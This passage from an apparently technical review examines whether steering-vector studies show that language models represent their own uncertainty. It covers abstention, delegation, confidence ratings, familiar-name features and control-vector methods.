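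One problem with that explanation is that the joint prompt asks for the rating *before* the solution. If the activations come from the end of the prompt, as elsewhere in the paper, the model hasn't yet done any reasoning that could cause contamination. The instruction to give a solution afterward would have to cause it alone.

A surface feature could also reverse the sign. Suppose problem length strongly affects the activations. If the model gets short problems right more often, the accuracy direction points from long problems towards short ones. If the joint prompt makes the model give long problems higher ratings, the confidence direction points the other way, and the two look opposed even though neither measures the model's uncertainty. Comparing problems of equal length would test this. Until someone does, the reversal shows that the relation between such directions can change with the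 prompt, which weakens claims that they are independent of it. It doesn't show that a signal of uncertainty changed its meaning.

### Self-evaluation in other subjects and languages

In *Steering Self-Evaluation*, Hegde studied how models assess the steps of their own reasoning. Hegde found a direction for this behaviour and reports that steering along it works across subjects, such as maths and medicine, and across languages, such as English and Spanish. Hegde concludes that the direction captures a fundamental, abstract representation of self-evaluation.

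The change of language makes it unlikely that the vector only promotes particular English words. But self-evaluation in written reasoning is also a writing habit. A direction that makes a model stop and check its last step would be useful in any subject or language, and it could trigger checks equally often whether or not the model is sure of the step. Connecting the vector with uncertainty would require evidence that the direction is naturally more active before steps where repeated samples disagree.

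### Unanswerable videos and unanswerable questions

Vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, are a larger change of setting. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes with questions, and each pair has one answerable and one unanswerable member. In some unanswerable videos a wall hides the outcome, and in others the video stops before an unpredictable process has finished. Other pairs use the same video twice and change only the question, which either asks for a detail the video couldn't show or includes a false premise, such as asking for the weight of the colour red.

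They built a direction for each of the four types by subtracting the average activation on answerable items from the average on unanswerable ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they scaled each direction to the same length and applied it to items of a different type. They added the direction on answerable items to make the model abstain, and subtracted it on unanswerable items to make the model answer. The table shows abstention rates before and after this intervention, in per cent, with 50 pairs per row. In these runs, they prompted the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

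| Direction from | Tested on | Answerable items, direction added | Unanswerable items, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcome | Cut-off video | 18 → 90 | 76 → 0 |
| Cut-off video | Hidden outcome | 0 → 2 | 46 → 40 |
| Unobservable detail | Cut-off video | 18 → 100 | 76 → 4 |
| Unobservable detail | Hidden outcome | 0 → 48 | 46 → 14 |
| False premise | Cut-off video | 18 → 96 | 76 → 18 |
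| False premise | Hidden outcome | 0 → 4 | 46 → 28 |
| Hidden outcome | False premise | 18 → 90 | 90 → 60 |
| Cut-off video | Unobservable detail | 0 → 2 | 100 → 90 |

The transfer from text to video is impressive. Subtracting a direction built from unanswerable questions stopped the model from abstaining on most of the cut-off videos, where the question was fine and only the visual evidence was missing. The source pairs shared the same video, so nothing visual could have entered the direction. The general prompt also differed between extraction and steering, so the prompt's layout is unlikely to explain the transfer.

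The evidence for transfer from video to text is weaker than the table suggests. The textual sets reuse the ordinary videos and questions as their answerable items, so adding the hidden-outcome direction gives the same result (18 → 90) in two rows. Only the last column tests textual uncertainty, where the hidden-outcome direction lowered abstention from 90% to 60% and the cut-off direction lowered it from 100% to 90%. A repeat in Gemma 4 E4B showed the same imbalance: subtracting the unobservable-detail direction cut abstention on hidden outcomes from 70% to 36%, but subtracting the hidden-outcome direction barely changed abstention on the textual items, from 88% to 86%.

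Pramono and colleagues conclude that the two directions built from hidden-outcome scenes, one visual and one textual, carry a general signal that evidence is missing, while the cut-off direction is specific to its own videos. The results in the table could also mean that cut-off videos are just easier to push towards abstention, whatever the direction represents. Every direction tested on those videos worked, including the cut-off direction itself, which raised abstention to 70% in a separate test with simpler grading. On hidden outcomes, the only directions that worked well when added were the two built from those same scenes, with 48% for unobservable details and 46% for hidden outcomes. Testing random vectors on the cut-off videos would show how easily abstention rises there, but the researchers don't report any such test.

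The angles between directions don't help much either in deciding whether the signal is general. The hidden-outcome and cut-off directions are almost at right angles (cosine similarity −0.05), yet the hidden-outcome direction induced more abstention on the cut-off videos than the cut-off direction did. The two might be separate signals that both affect abstention, or they might feed into the same later computation.

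A more basic limit is that these experiments measure whether an item is answerable, not whether the model is uncertain. A model can be certain that an item is unanswerable, or certain of an answer it has made up. Across six vision-language models, between 87% and 99% of the sampled failures to abstain contained an observation that wasn't in the video. One could test whether the direction follows the model's own indecision by sampling several answers to each unanswerable video and checking whether the direction is more active when the answers disagree. Pramono and colleagues recognise that the direction could represent a general style of hedging, although they consider the transfer between modalities evidence against this.

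### When the prompt blocks the effect

Qwen3-VL barely responded to the same steering unless the prompt invited it to say "I don't know". Averaged over the eight rows, adding the directions raised abstention on answerable items from 0% to 1% under the ordinary prompt and from 11% to 54% under the prompt that invited abstention. Directions built with and without that invitation were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.97, and worked about equally well for steering.

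This is some of the best evidence that a representation can form under different prompts while its effect on behaviour changes. Unlike the contrast between notes in Miao and Ungar's study, this comparison used the same instructions for answerable and unanswerable items, so the effect of the instructions cancelled out.

Pramono and colleagues describe the ordinary prompt as a hard constraint on the output. They argue that if it had merely raised the threshold for abstaining, such strong steering should have had at least a modest effect. But Qwen always produced its most likely next token in these runs, so steering could have raised the probability of "I don't know" without changing the reply. Suppose that, at the point where the reply commits to an answer, that answer leads "I don't know" by 12 logits under the ordinary prompt and by 4 under the permissive one. A vector that closes the gap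 by 6 would then change the reply only under the permissive prompt. Reporting the logits would show whether the ordinary prompt blocked the signal or the signal was just too weak to change the reply.

The results in other models favour a threshold over a general rule. In Gemma, the directions built under the ordinary prompt raised abstention by 14 percentage points under both prompts, from 3% to 17% under the ordinary one and from 25% to 39% under the permissive one. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video, abstention reached about 50% under either prompt. Written cues can also have little effect on behaviour that starts near zero. Gemma 4 31B delegated only 0.7% of the time on one question set, and when Saxena and Upadhyay inserted their sentences of confidence and doubt into its reasoning there, the difference was just 1.3 percentage points.

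These three models come from different developers, but the researchers built new directions in each, so they reused the method rather than the vector itself. Similar behaviour across models can also have a shallower cause. *LLM Metacognition*, a research post from the company Pareto, reports that 19 frontier models show similar patterns of confidence regardless of their ability, and suggests that they have absorbed a common rule of thumb about difficulty from their training data.

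### From base models to chat models

A vector from a base model can be used without translation in the chat model trained from it, because the two have activations of the same size and the chat model started with the base model's weights. Miao and Ungar added their base-model vectors to the instruction-tuned versions and again measured mean stated confidence, in per cent.

| Instruction-tuned model | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
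|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 90.2 |

The vectors clearly still work, although in Llama and Qwen subtracting a small amount did little, and confidence collapsed only at higher strengths. Miao and Ungar suggest that the signal survives post-training and that chat models are overconfident because they fail to express it. But a vector's survival is weak evidence that it represents uncertainty. If instruction tuning leaves most of the network's organisation in place, a vector for "give a low number" should survive just as well as one for uncertainty.

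*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* hypothesizes that a model already contains some structure for evaluating its uncertainty, and that later training connects this structure to confidence ratings and decisions to delegate. Pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B's confidence ratings agreed better than chance with the spread of its answers in a separate pass. Instruction tuning improved the agreement, and so did LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

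Fine-tuning the model on the Delegate Game, where the labels mark only whether to answer or delegate, also made its confidence ratings follow its answer uncertainty more closely. If the model had learned only when to output the "delegate" token, we would not expect its ratings to improve. But it may have become better at recognising which questions are hard for it and used that in both tasks. This shared quantity would depend on the question, not on how settled the answer is. The transfer also doesn't show by itself that the shared quantity existed before fine-tuning, although the better-than-chance agreement at that stage makes this more plausible.

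The researchers also found that the directions for confidence ratings aligned with those for answer certainty. Miao and Ungar, however, found nearly orthogonal directions for stated confidence and accuracy in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Both results can be right, because the first study compared ratings with certainty and the second compared them with correctness, which differ whenever a model is confidently wrong. Fine-tuning may also have created some of the alignment. Fitting both kinds of probe to the same activations, before and after fine-tuning, would show how much each factor explains the difference between the results.

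Interventions on these directions changed the model's ratings while largely preserving its accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that the interventions disrupted the model generally. It also suggests that the directions come after the choice of answer, or are at least separate from it, as we would expect if the model computes a separate readout of certainty. However, Miao and Ungar found that with the joint prompt, stronger steering of the rating reduced the model's accuracy more.

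### Familiar names

Another direction also carries over from base to chat models, and there is a much clearer account of how it works. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied the activation at the last token of a name. They used sparse autoencoders trained on the base versions of Gemma 2 to find features that separate known names from unknown ones. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then ranked the features by their weakest result across the four categories and chose the top ones, so that each had to work for all four.

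Researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about unknown names, with 100 questions in each category. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost all of them. They also tried ten random features at the same layer and strength, a control that most studies of uncertainty lack. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also very strong, at about twice the length of the activation.

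The ablation is more informative than the one in the Llama-3.3-70B study. The researchers changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the "unknown" direction, and the 2B model declined far fewer questions. The direction therefore seems to contribute to that model's normal decisions to decline. Developers train chat models to decline questions they can't answer, and that training appears to have used a feature that already existed.

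But the feature looks more like recognition of a name than uncertainty about an answer. It was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which resemble famous names with a detail changed. A model could detect these from the spelling or from an unusual combination of words. Also, in a prompt such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the model computes the activation on the title before it processes the words that specify which fact is needed. The activation would be the same if the prompt were about the film's running time in Norway, even though the model might be confident about the director and very uncertain about the running time.

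Strengthening the "unknown" feature may also make the model uncertain instead of signalling that it already is. Ferrando and colleagues found that this steering made later attention heads attend less to the name, including heads that normally retrieve facts about it, so the model may decline because it has failed to retrieve the answer. Strengthening the "known" feature had the opposite effect on attention, and in one example it led the model to invent a birth date for a non-existent baseball player.

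The features affected more than one behaviour. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, steering slightly shifted its preference between "yes" and "no" in the expected direction. Both behaviours concern knowledge of a name, so a signal of familiarity is enough to explain them. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model's awareness of whether it knows a name need not imply other forms of self-knowledge and may be specific to recalling facts.

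They looked separately for a feature of uncertainty about the answer itself. In an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, they read activations after the whole question and compared correct answers with errors, excluding questions the model declined to answer. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was also active on descriptions of uncertainty, such as "for reasons unknown" and reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The feature may represent a general concept of not knowing that the model also applies to itself. Alternatively, the unfamiliar names in the questions may have activated a concept that the model normally uses to understand other people's writing.

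Asking several questions about each name would make it easier to separate familiarity from certainty. For each name familiar to a model, researchers could compare a question it always answers the same way with one on which its answers vary. A vector built from that contrast couldn't depend on recognising the name. If it also changed delegation on arithmetic questions, which contain no names, familiarity would no longer explain the transfer.

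## Tests of the surface-feature explanation

Most results from testing vectors on new prompts and tasks are averages over many questions. An average can hide questions on which a vector has no effect or the opposite of the intended effect, and these failures are often the best clue to what the vector represents. Researchers have mostly studied such failures in vectors for attitudes and personality traits, not uncertainty.

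Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 behaviours in two older chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Every question had two answers, one of which matched the behaviour. They added a steering vector at seven strengths and measured how much higher the matching answer's logit was than the other's. They then fitted a line to this difference against steering strength and used its slope as a measure of steerability.

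The slope varied widely between questions. For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. Near-certainty on some questions can't explain this, because it shrinks changes in probability but not in logits, and it wouldn't reverse their sign.

### Biases that survive balancing

Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the matching answer, so that the vectors wouldn't simply encode "A". Some vectors still worked much better when the matching answer was A, and others when it was B. On yes-or-no questions, how well the vectors worked also depended on whether the matching answer was "yes" or "no". These biases explained much of the variation for some behaviours and little of it for others.

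Suppose a vector raises the matching answer by 1 logit whatever its letter, but also raises A by 2 relative to B. The gap in favour of the matching answer then changes by +3 when that answer is A and by −1 when it is B. On a test set where the matching answer is A half the time, the mean change is +1, so the vector looks moderately effective even though it shifts the model away from the matching answer on half the questions.

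Some uncertainty studies balance answer letters or numbers while building a vector, as Kumaran and colleagues did with the four real options in their abstention study. Balancing is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector acts equally on every token, so researchers still need to swap the answer tokens in the test prompts.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Across behaviours, steerability with and without these instructions correlated at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, though the vectors were weaker on average when the instructions were present. The vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. A claim that a vector works regardless of the prompt therefore needs tests on prompts that change the model's behaviour a lot, such as wordings that make it abstain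 rarely or often.

The same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models, with a correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. If so, steering could succeed in several models because they all pick up the same regularity in the examples.

### Seven prompt formats and their vectors

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares steering vectors for 36 behaviours in only one model, Llama-2-7B. For each behaviour, the researchers built vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats. The formats differed in whether the prompt already contained an answer, an instruction for or against the behaviour, or five worked examples. The researchers then tested all the vectors on one plain format.

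Vectors from every format worked on average, and no format was clearly best. The vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, though this share varied from 3% to 50% by behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because vectors from different large samples of the same format had similarities above 0.99.

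For a vector supposed to be independent of the prompt, we can treat each format's vector as a shared part $u$ plus a part $s_p$ specific to that format:

$$v_p = u + s_p$$

If the format-specific parts are equally long and at right angles to $u$ and to one another, a similarity of 0.5 between two formats means that each vector has a similarity of 0.71 to $u$. Averaging the vectors from seven formats raises this to about 0.94, because the specific parts partly cancel. If the similarity between formats is only 0.07, the average reaches only 0.59. Averaging over formats and testing on a held-out one would therefore support a claim of prompt independence better than using a single format. The shared part could still be a surface feature common to all the formats.

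Pramono and colleagues built one direction with a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know" and another with a prompt that didn't. These two directions were much more alike than the directions from the seven formats. That is encouraging, but the two prompts also differed much less than the seven formats did.

### What agreement among examples predicts

If $d_i$ is the difference in activations for pair $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference, the agreement among the $n$ pairs is their mean cosine similarity to that average:

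$$\bar c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i\cdot\bar d}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar d\rVert}$$

In the Llama-2 experiments, behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found the same in six newer models. The best predictor of steerability it tested was a related ratio, the squared distance between the two groups' means divided by the total variance within the groups. This ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. In artificial activations with a known feature direction, the ratio also closely tracked how well the vector recovered that direction.

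High agreement means that the examples differ consistently, but they may not differ in the intended way. If every low-confidence example contains an instruction to be cautious and no high-confidence example does, the differences will agree very well and the vector will probably steer strongly. Agreement is therefore useful for predicting when a vector will fail, but it can't distinguish the shared-signal account from the surface-feature account. The artificial data was designed so that the feature that differed consistently was the intended one.

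Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends the Llama-2 work and measures how many examples a stable vector needs. For most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs had a similarity above 0.9 to one from 500 pairs. Vectors for less steerable behaviours needed more pairs to become stable.

Kumaran and colleagues used only 25 trials per group, with different questions in each group, so the differences between questions didn't cancel as they do in pairs and added noise to the vectors. The vectors still worked on new questions, but the noise makes the angles between them harder to interpret. If two vectors each have a similarity of 0.8 to their noise-free versions, and the noise is independent, we would expect a similarity of only 0.64 between them even if both represent the same thing. Building each vector twice, from separate halves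 of the trials, would show how much of a reduction in similarity to expect from noise.

Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Tan and colleagues also raise the possibility that one dataset covers several behaviours that the model represents separately. A dataset of uncertainty examples could easily have this problem if it mixes ambiguous questions with obscure ones.

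### Control vectors and their limits

In 109 settings across seven behaviours and four models, Raj compared learned vectors with the three kinds of control described earlier: random vectors of the same length, vectors from shuffled labels, and random vectors adjusted to change unrelated outputs equally. The learned vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the average for each control in each model was between −0.011 and 0.014, a difference too large for general disruption to explain.

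Strong control vectors that push in opposite directions can average out to near zero, so Raj also checked how often the learned vector beat the 97.5th percentile of 20 controls. It did so in 96% of settings against random vectors of equal length and 84% against random vectors matched on output, but only 72% against vectors from shuffled labels.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) explain why shuffled labels are a harder comparison. They studied a vector that made Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's mistake, and matched 320 controls of each kind on how much they changed unrelated outputs. Shuffling reverses each pair's difference with probability one half before averaging. A quarter of the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the real one, and the four that beat it all had a similarity above 0.8.

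The reason is easiest to see if all the pairs have the same difference $d$. However the reversals fall, their average is a multiple of $d$ or $-d$. Restoring its strength then gives back the real vector or its opposite. More generally, if $u$ is the unit vector along the average difference, the standard deviation of the similarity is roughly

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i\cdot u)^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}}$$

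For their vector, this formula gave 0.61 and the actual figure was 0.58. Using more pairs doesn't reduce this figure much, because the part along $u$ and the total length shrink at the same rate. So when the examples agree well, which makes steering strong, shuffling often recreates the vector it should be a control for. Reversing exactly half the pairs avoids much of this problem, because whatever all the pairs share cancels out. Luo and colleagues used a version of that design in later tests.

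Random vectors also had an effect in this experiment, in the same direction as the real vector's effect and 26% as large on average. Perhaps the model tended to agree with the user, and any disturbance weakened that tendency. Similarly, a disturbance could raise abstention in a model that usually answers, so researchers should compare a rise in abstention with the rise from random vectors, not with zero.

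When all three kinds of control were pooled, vectors with a similarity of about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect. So even a strong effect only loosely determines the direction. Raj similarly cautions that an effect specific to the learned direction doesn't make that direction the model's only mechanism for the behaviour.

Luo and colleagues also varied whether the user was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods each, and in all four combinations the vector improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it lowered the score when the user was right, as we would expect if the vector made the model oppose users in general. None of the control vectors in Raj's study could have revealed this, because a general tendency to oppose users would also be specific to the vector.

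An equivalent test for uncertainty would reverse the delegation rule by telling the model to answer the questions it is unsure of and delegate those it is sure of. Adding a vector for uncertainty should then reduce delegation, while adding a vector for the act of delegating should still increase it.

### Written ratings that change later decisions

Words about uncertainty can change a model's behaviour whether or not they are accurate. In Theron (2026), *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, four open-weight models solved maths problems in steps and rated their confidence after each one. At the first wrong step, as identified by Claude Opus 5.5, the models' average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. When steps at the same position were compared, the ratings separated wrong steps from sound ones with an AUROC of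 only 0.50 to 0.56.

Theron then replaced the ratings. As described earlier, a tag of 10% led to more corrections after a wrong step than a tag of 95% did. In three of the four models, a tag of 50% worked almost as well as 10%. But after a *sound* step, the 10% tag reduced the share of solutions that ended correctly:

| Model | With a 95% tag | With a 10% tag |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 89.1% |
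| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The models therefore acted on unwarranted doubt, much as they did when Saxena and Upadhyay inserted a sentence of doubt. They may have had a better internal signal that their ratings didn't reflect, but any such signal wasn't strong enough to cancel the tag's effect.

A steering vector might change a model's decision only by making it write hedges or ratings first. Researchers could test this by leaving the vector in place but replacing those words with the ones from an unsteered run. If the decision still shifts, the written words aren't the whole explanation. This is less of a concern in Kumaran and colleagues' abstention study, because the first token of Gemma's reply was the decision.

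### Uncertainty about a company

A vector can also represent uncertainty in the world that a text describes. In *Localization and Steering of Economic Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Wang, Pérez and colleagues built directions from pairs of statements on the same economic topic. One statement in each pair made the future sound unpredictable and the other made it sound settled, whether the news was good or bad. They used one set of 200 pairs made from templates and a second set of 200 pairs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in more natural language.

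In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions from the natural and templated statements had a cosine similarity of 0.50. The direction from the natural statements separated the templated ones perfectly. The direction from the templated statements classified the natural ones with only 67% accuracy when the cut-off was zero, but a classifier that also used the positions and spread of the two groups reached 95.5%. The low accuracy was therefore partly due to the cut-off rather than missing information.

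The researchers then had the model divide $1,000 between a company's stock and safe government bonds, given the company's finances and an excerpt from a real earnings call. Adding the direction from the natural statements generally moved money into bonds, and subtracting it moved money into the stock. This happened whether or not the excerpt sounded certain. However, adding a small amount of the direction raised the stock's share, and at the highest strengths the model often allocated more than $1,000.

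The model's reply was an amount of money, so the direction can't have worked just by making the original task's label "high uncertainty" more likely. It seems to carry information about the company's prospects that the model uses when investing. But this is different from uncertainty about the model's own decision, because a model can be confident that bonds are the right choice when a company's future is unpredictable.

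A cautious choice after steering is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents self-doubt, since a vector representing risk in the world would also produce it. Researchers could test which one a vector represents by adding the economic vector while a model answers trivia with an option to abstain, and by adding a vector for the model's own confidence while it classifies earnings calls. If the economic vector changed only the classifications and the confidence vector changed only the trivia responses, that would be good evidence that the model represents the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

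### Why the choice of questions matters

The same steering vector can appear strong or weak depending on how undecided the model already is. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.2-3B's written solutions to multiple-choice problems. At each token, they sampled many continuations to estimate the probability of each final answer. They also started steering at each token in turn, using a vector built from solutions that ended in a particular answer.

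In their main example, steering towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss". The sampled continuations then shifted sharply towards a 3% loss, and steering almost stopped working. Across the tokens of this solution, the log of steering success correlated at 0.57 with the log of the correct answer's probability without steering.

The correlation comes from one answer to one question, and neighbouring tokens in a solution aren't independent. It also involves the target answer's probability rather than entropy, so it might only mean that steering works better towards answers the model might have given anyway. Still, we should expect some link with indecision, because a fixed change in the logits shifts probabilities most when the options are close in probability.

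A vector may raise abstention more on one dataset than another because the model was already closer to abstaining there, so the difference needn't mean that the vector represents something specific to that dataset. Reporting changes in logits, and comparing questions on which the model started out similarly close to abstaining, would remove most of this problem.

Zur and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether models have information about their *own* decisions. They trained one linear probe to predict the probabilities of Llama's final answers from Llama's activations, and another to predict the same probabilities from Gemma-2-2B's activations on the same text. On ten problems, the best comparison they report gave an average error of 0.11 for Llama's activations and 0.19 for Gemma's. Always predicting the majority answer gave an error of 0.85.

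Any capable reader of the text could evidently have found most of the information, but Llama's activations held somewhat more. This is modest evidence against the view that models only recognise hard questions. But Llama is also the larger of the two models, so its activations might be better for predicting any model's answers. Repeating the test on solutions written by Gemma would settle this, since Gemma's activations should predict the answers better than Llama's if a model's activations hold extra information about its own answers.

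### Which rivals the uncertainty studies exclude

The table applies these tests to the steering studies from earlier sections.

| Rival explanation | Best evidence against it | Where it remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Push on an answer token | Kumaran's vectors came from activations before the model had read about abstaining | Kumaran and colleagues' abstention vector; delegation in Llama-3.3-70B; the forced choices with no right answer |
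| Request or unsure tone | Kumaran and colleagues compared trials that all had the same instructions | The forced choices; Miao and Ungar's confidence ratings |
| Difficulty or familiarity | The forced choices had no right answer to find | Nearly all the steering studies that used factual questions |
| General disruption | Opposite vectors had opposite effects on abstention; Ferrando and colleagues also tested random features | Pramono and colleagues' cut-off videos; part of Sadeghi and Becker's effect on unstable answers |
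| Several signals moved together | None of the studies tests this directly | All the studies that report more than one behaviour |

General disruption is the easiest rival explanation to dismiss as a full explanation. The opposite effects of opposite vectors and the activation swaps in the stated-confidence study are both strong evidence against it. But few of the studies used controls as strict as Raj's, so disruption could still explain part of the reported effects.

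Difficulty and familiarity are much harder to exclude. They don't depend on a particular wording, so they persist across new prompts, new answer tokens, translation and most changes of task. Comparisons with random and shuffled vectors can't exclude them either, because a familiarity vector would outperform those controls just as an uncertainty vector would. Ruling out these explanations requires different examples, such as the questions matched for familiarity suggested earlier.

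Most of the rival explanations fail in at least one study, but the studies used different vectors, so ruling out an explanation for one vector doesn't rule it out for another. The forced-choice direction may reflect the request to be uncertain, though it isn't confounded with difficulty, while Kumaran's vectors don't depend on such a request but may reflect familiarity.

A further experiment could combine the strengths of these by applying Kumaran's stated-confidence vector, unchanged, while a model chooses between words such as "lamp" and "river", with a third option to pass. The prompt would not mention certainty, and the researchers would vary which word the model favoured and which token meant "pass". If the vector made the model pass more often in all these variations, and matched random vectors did not, the effect would be hard to explain by a push on one token, a request in the prompt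 or familiarity with the subject. If the vector had no effect, it might still represent confidence in factual answers, but it would be a poor candidate for a signal that governs decisions in general.
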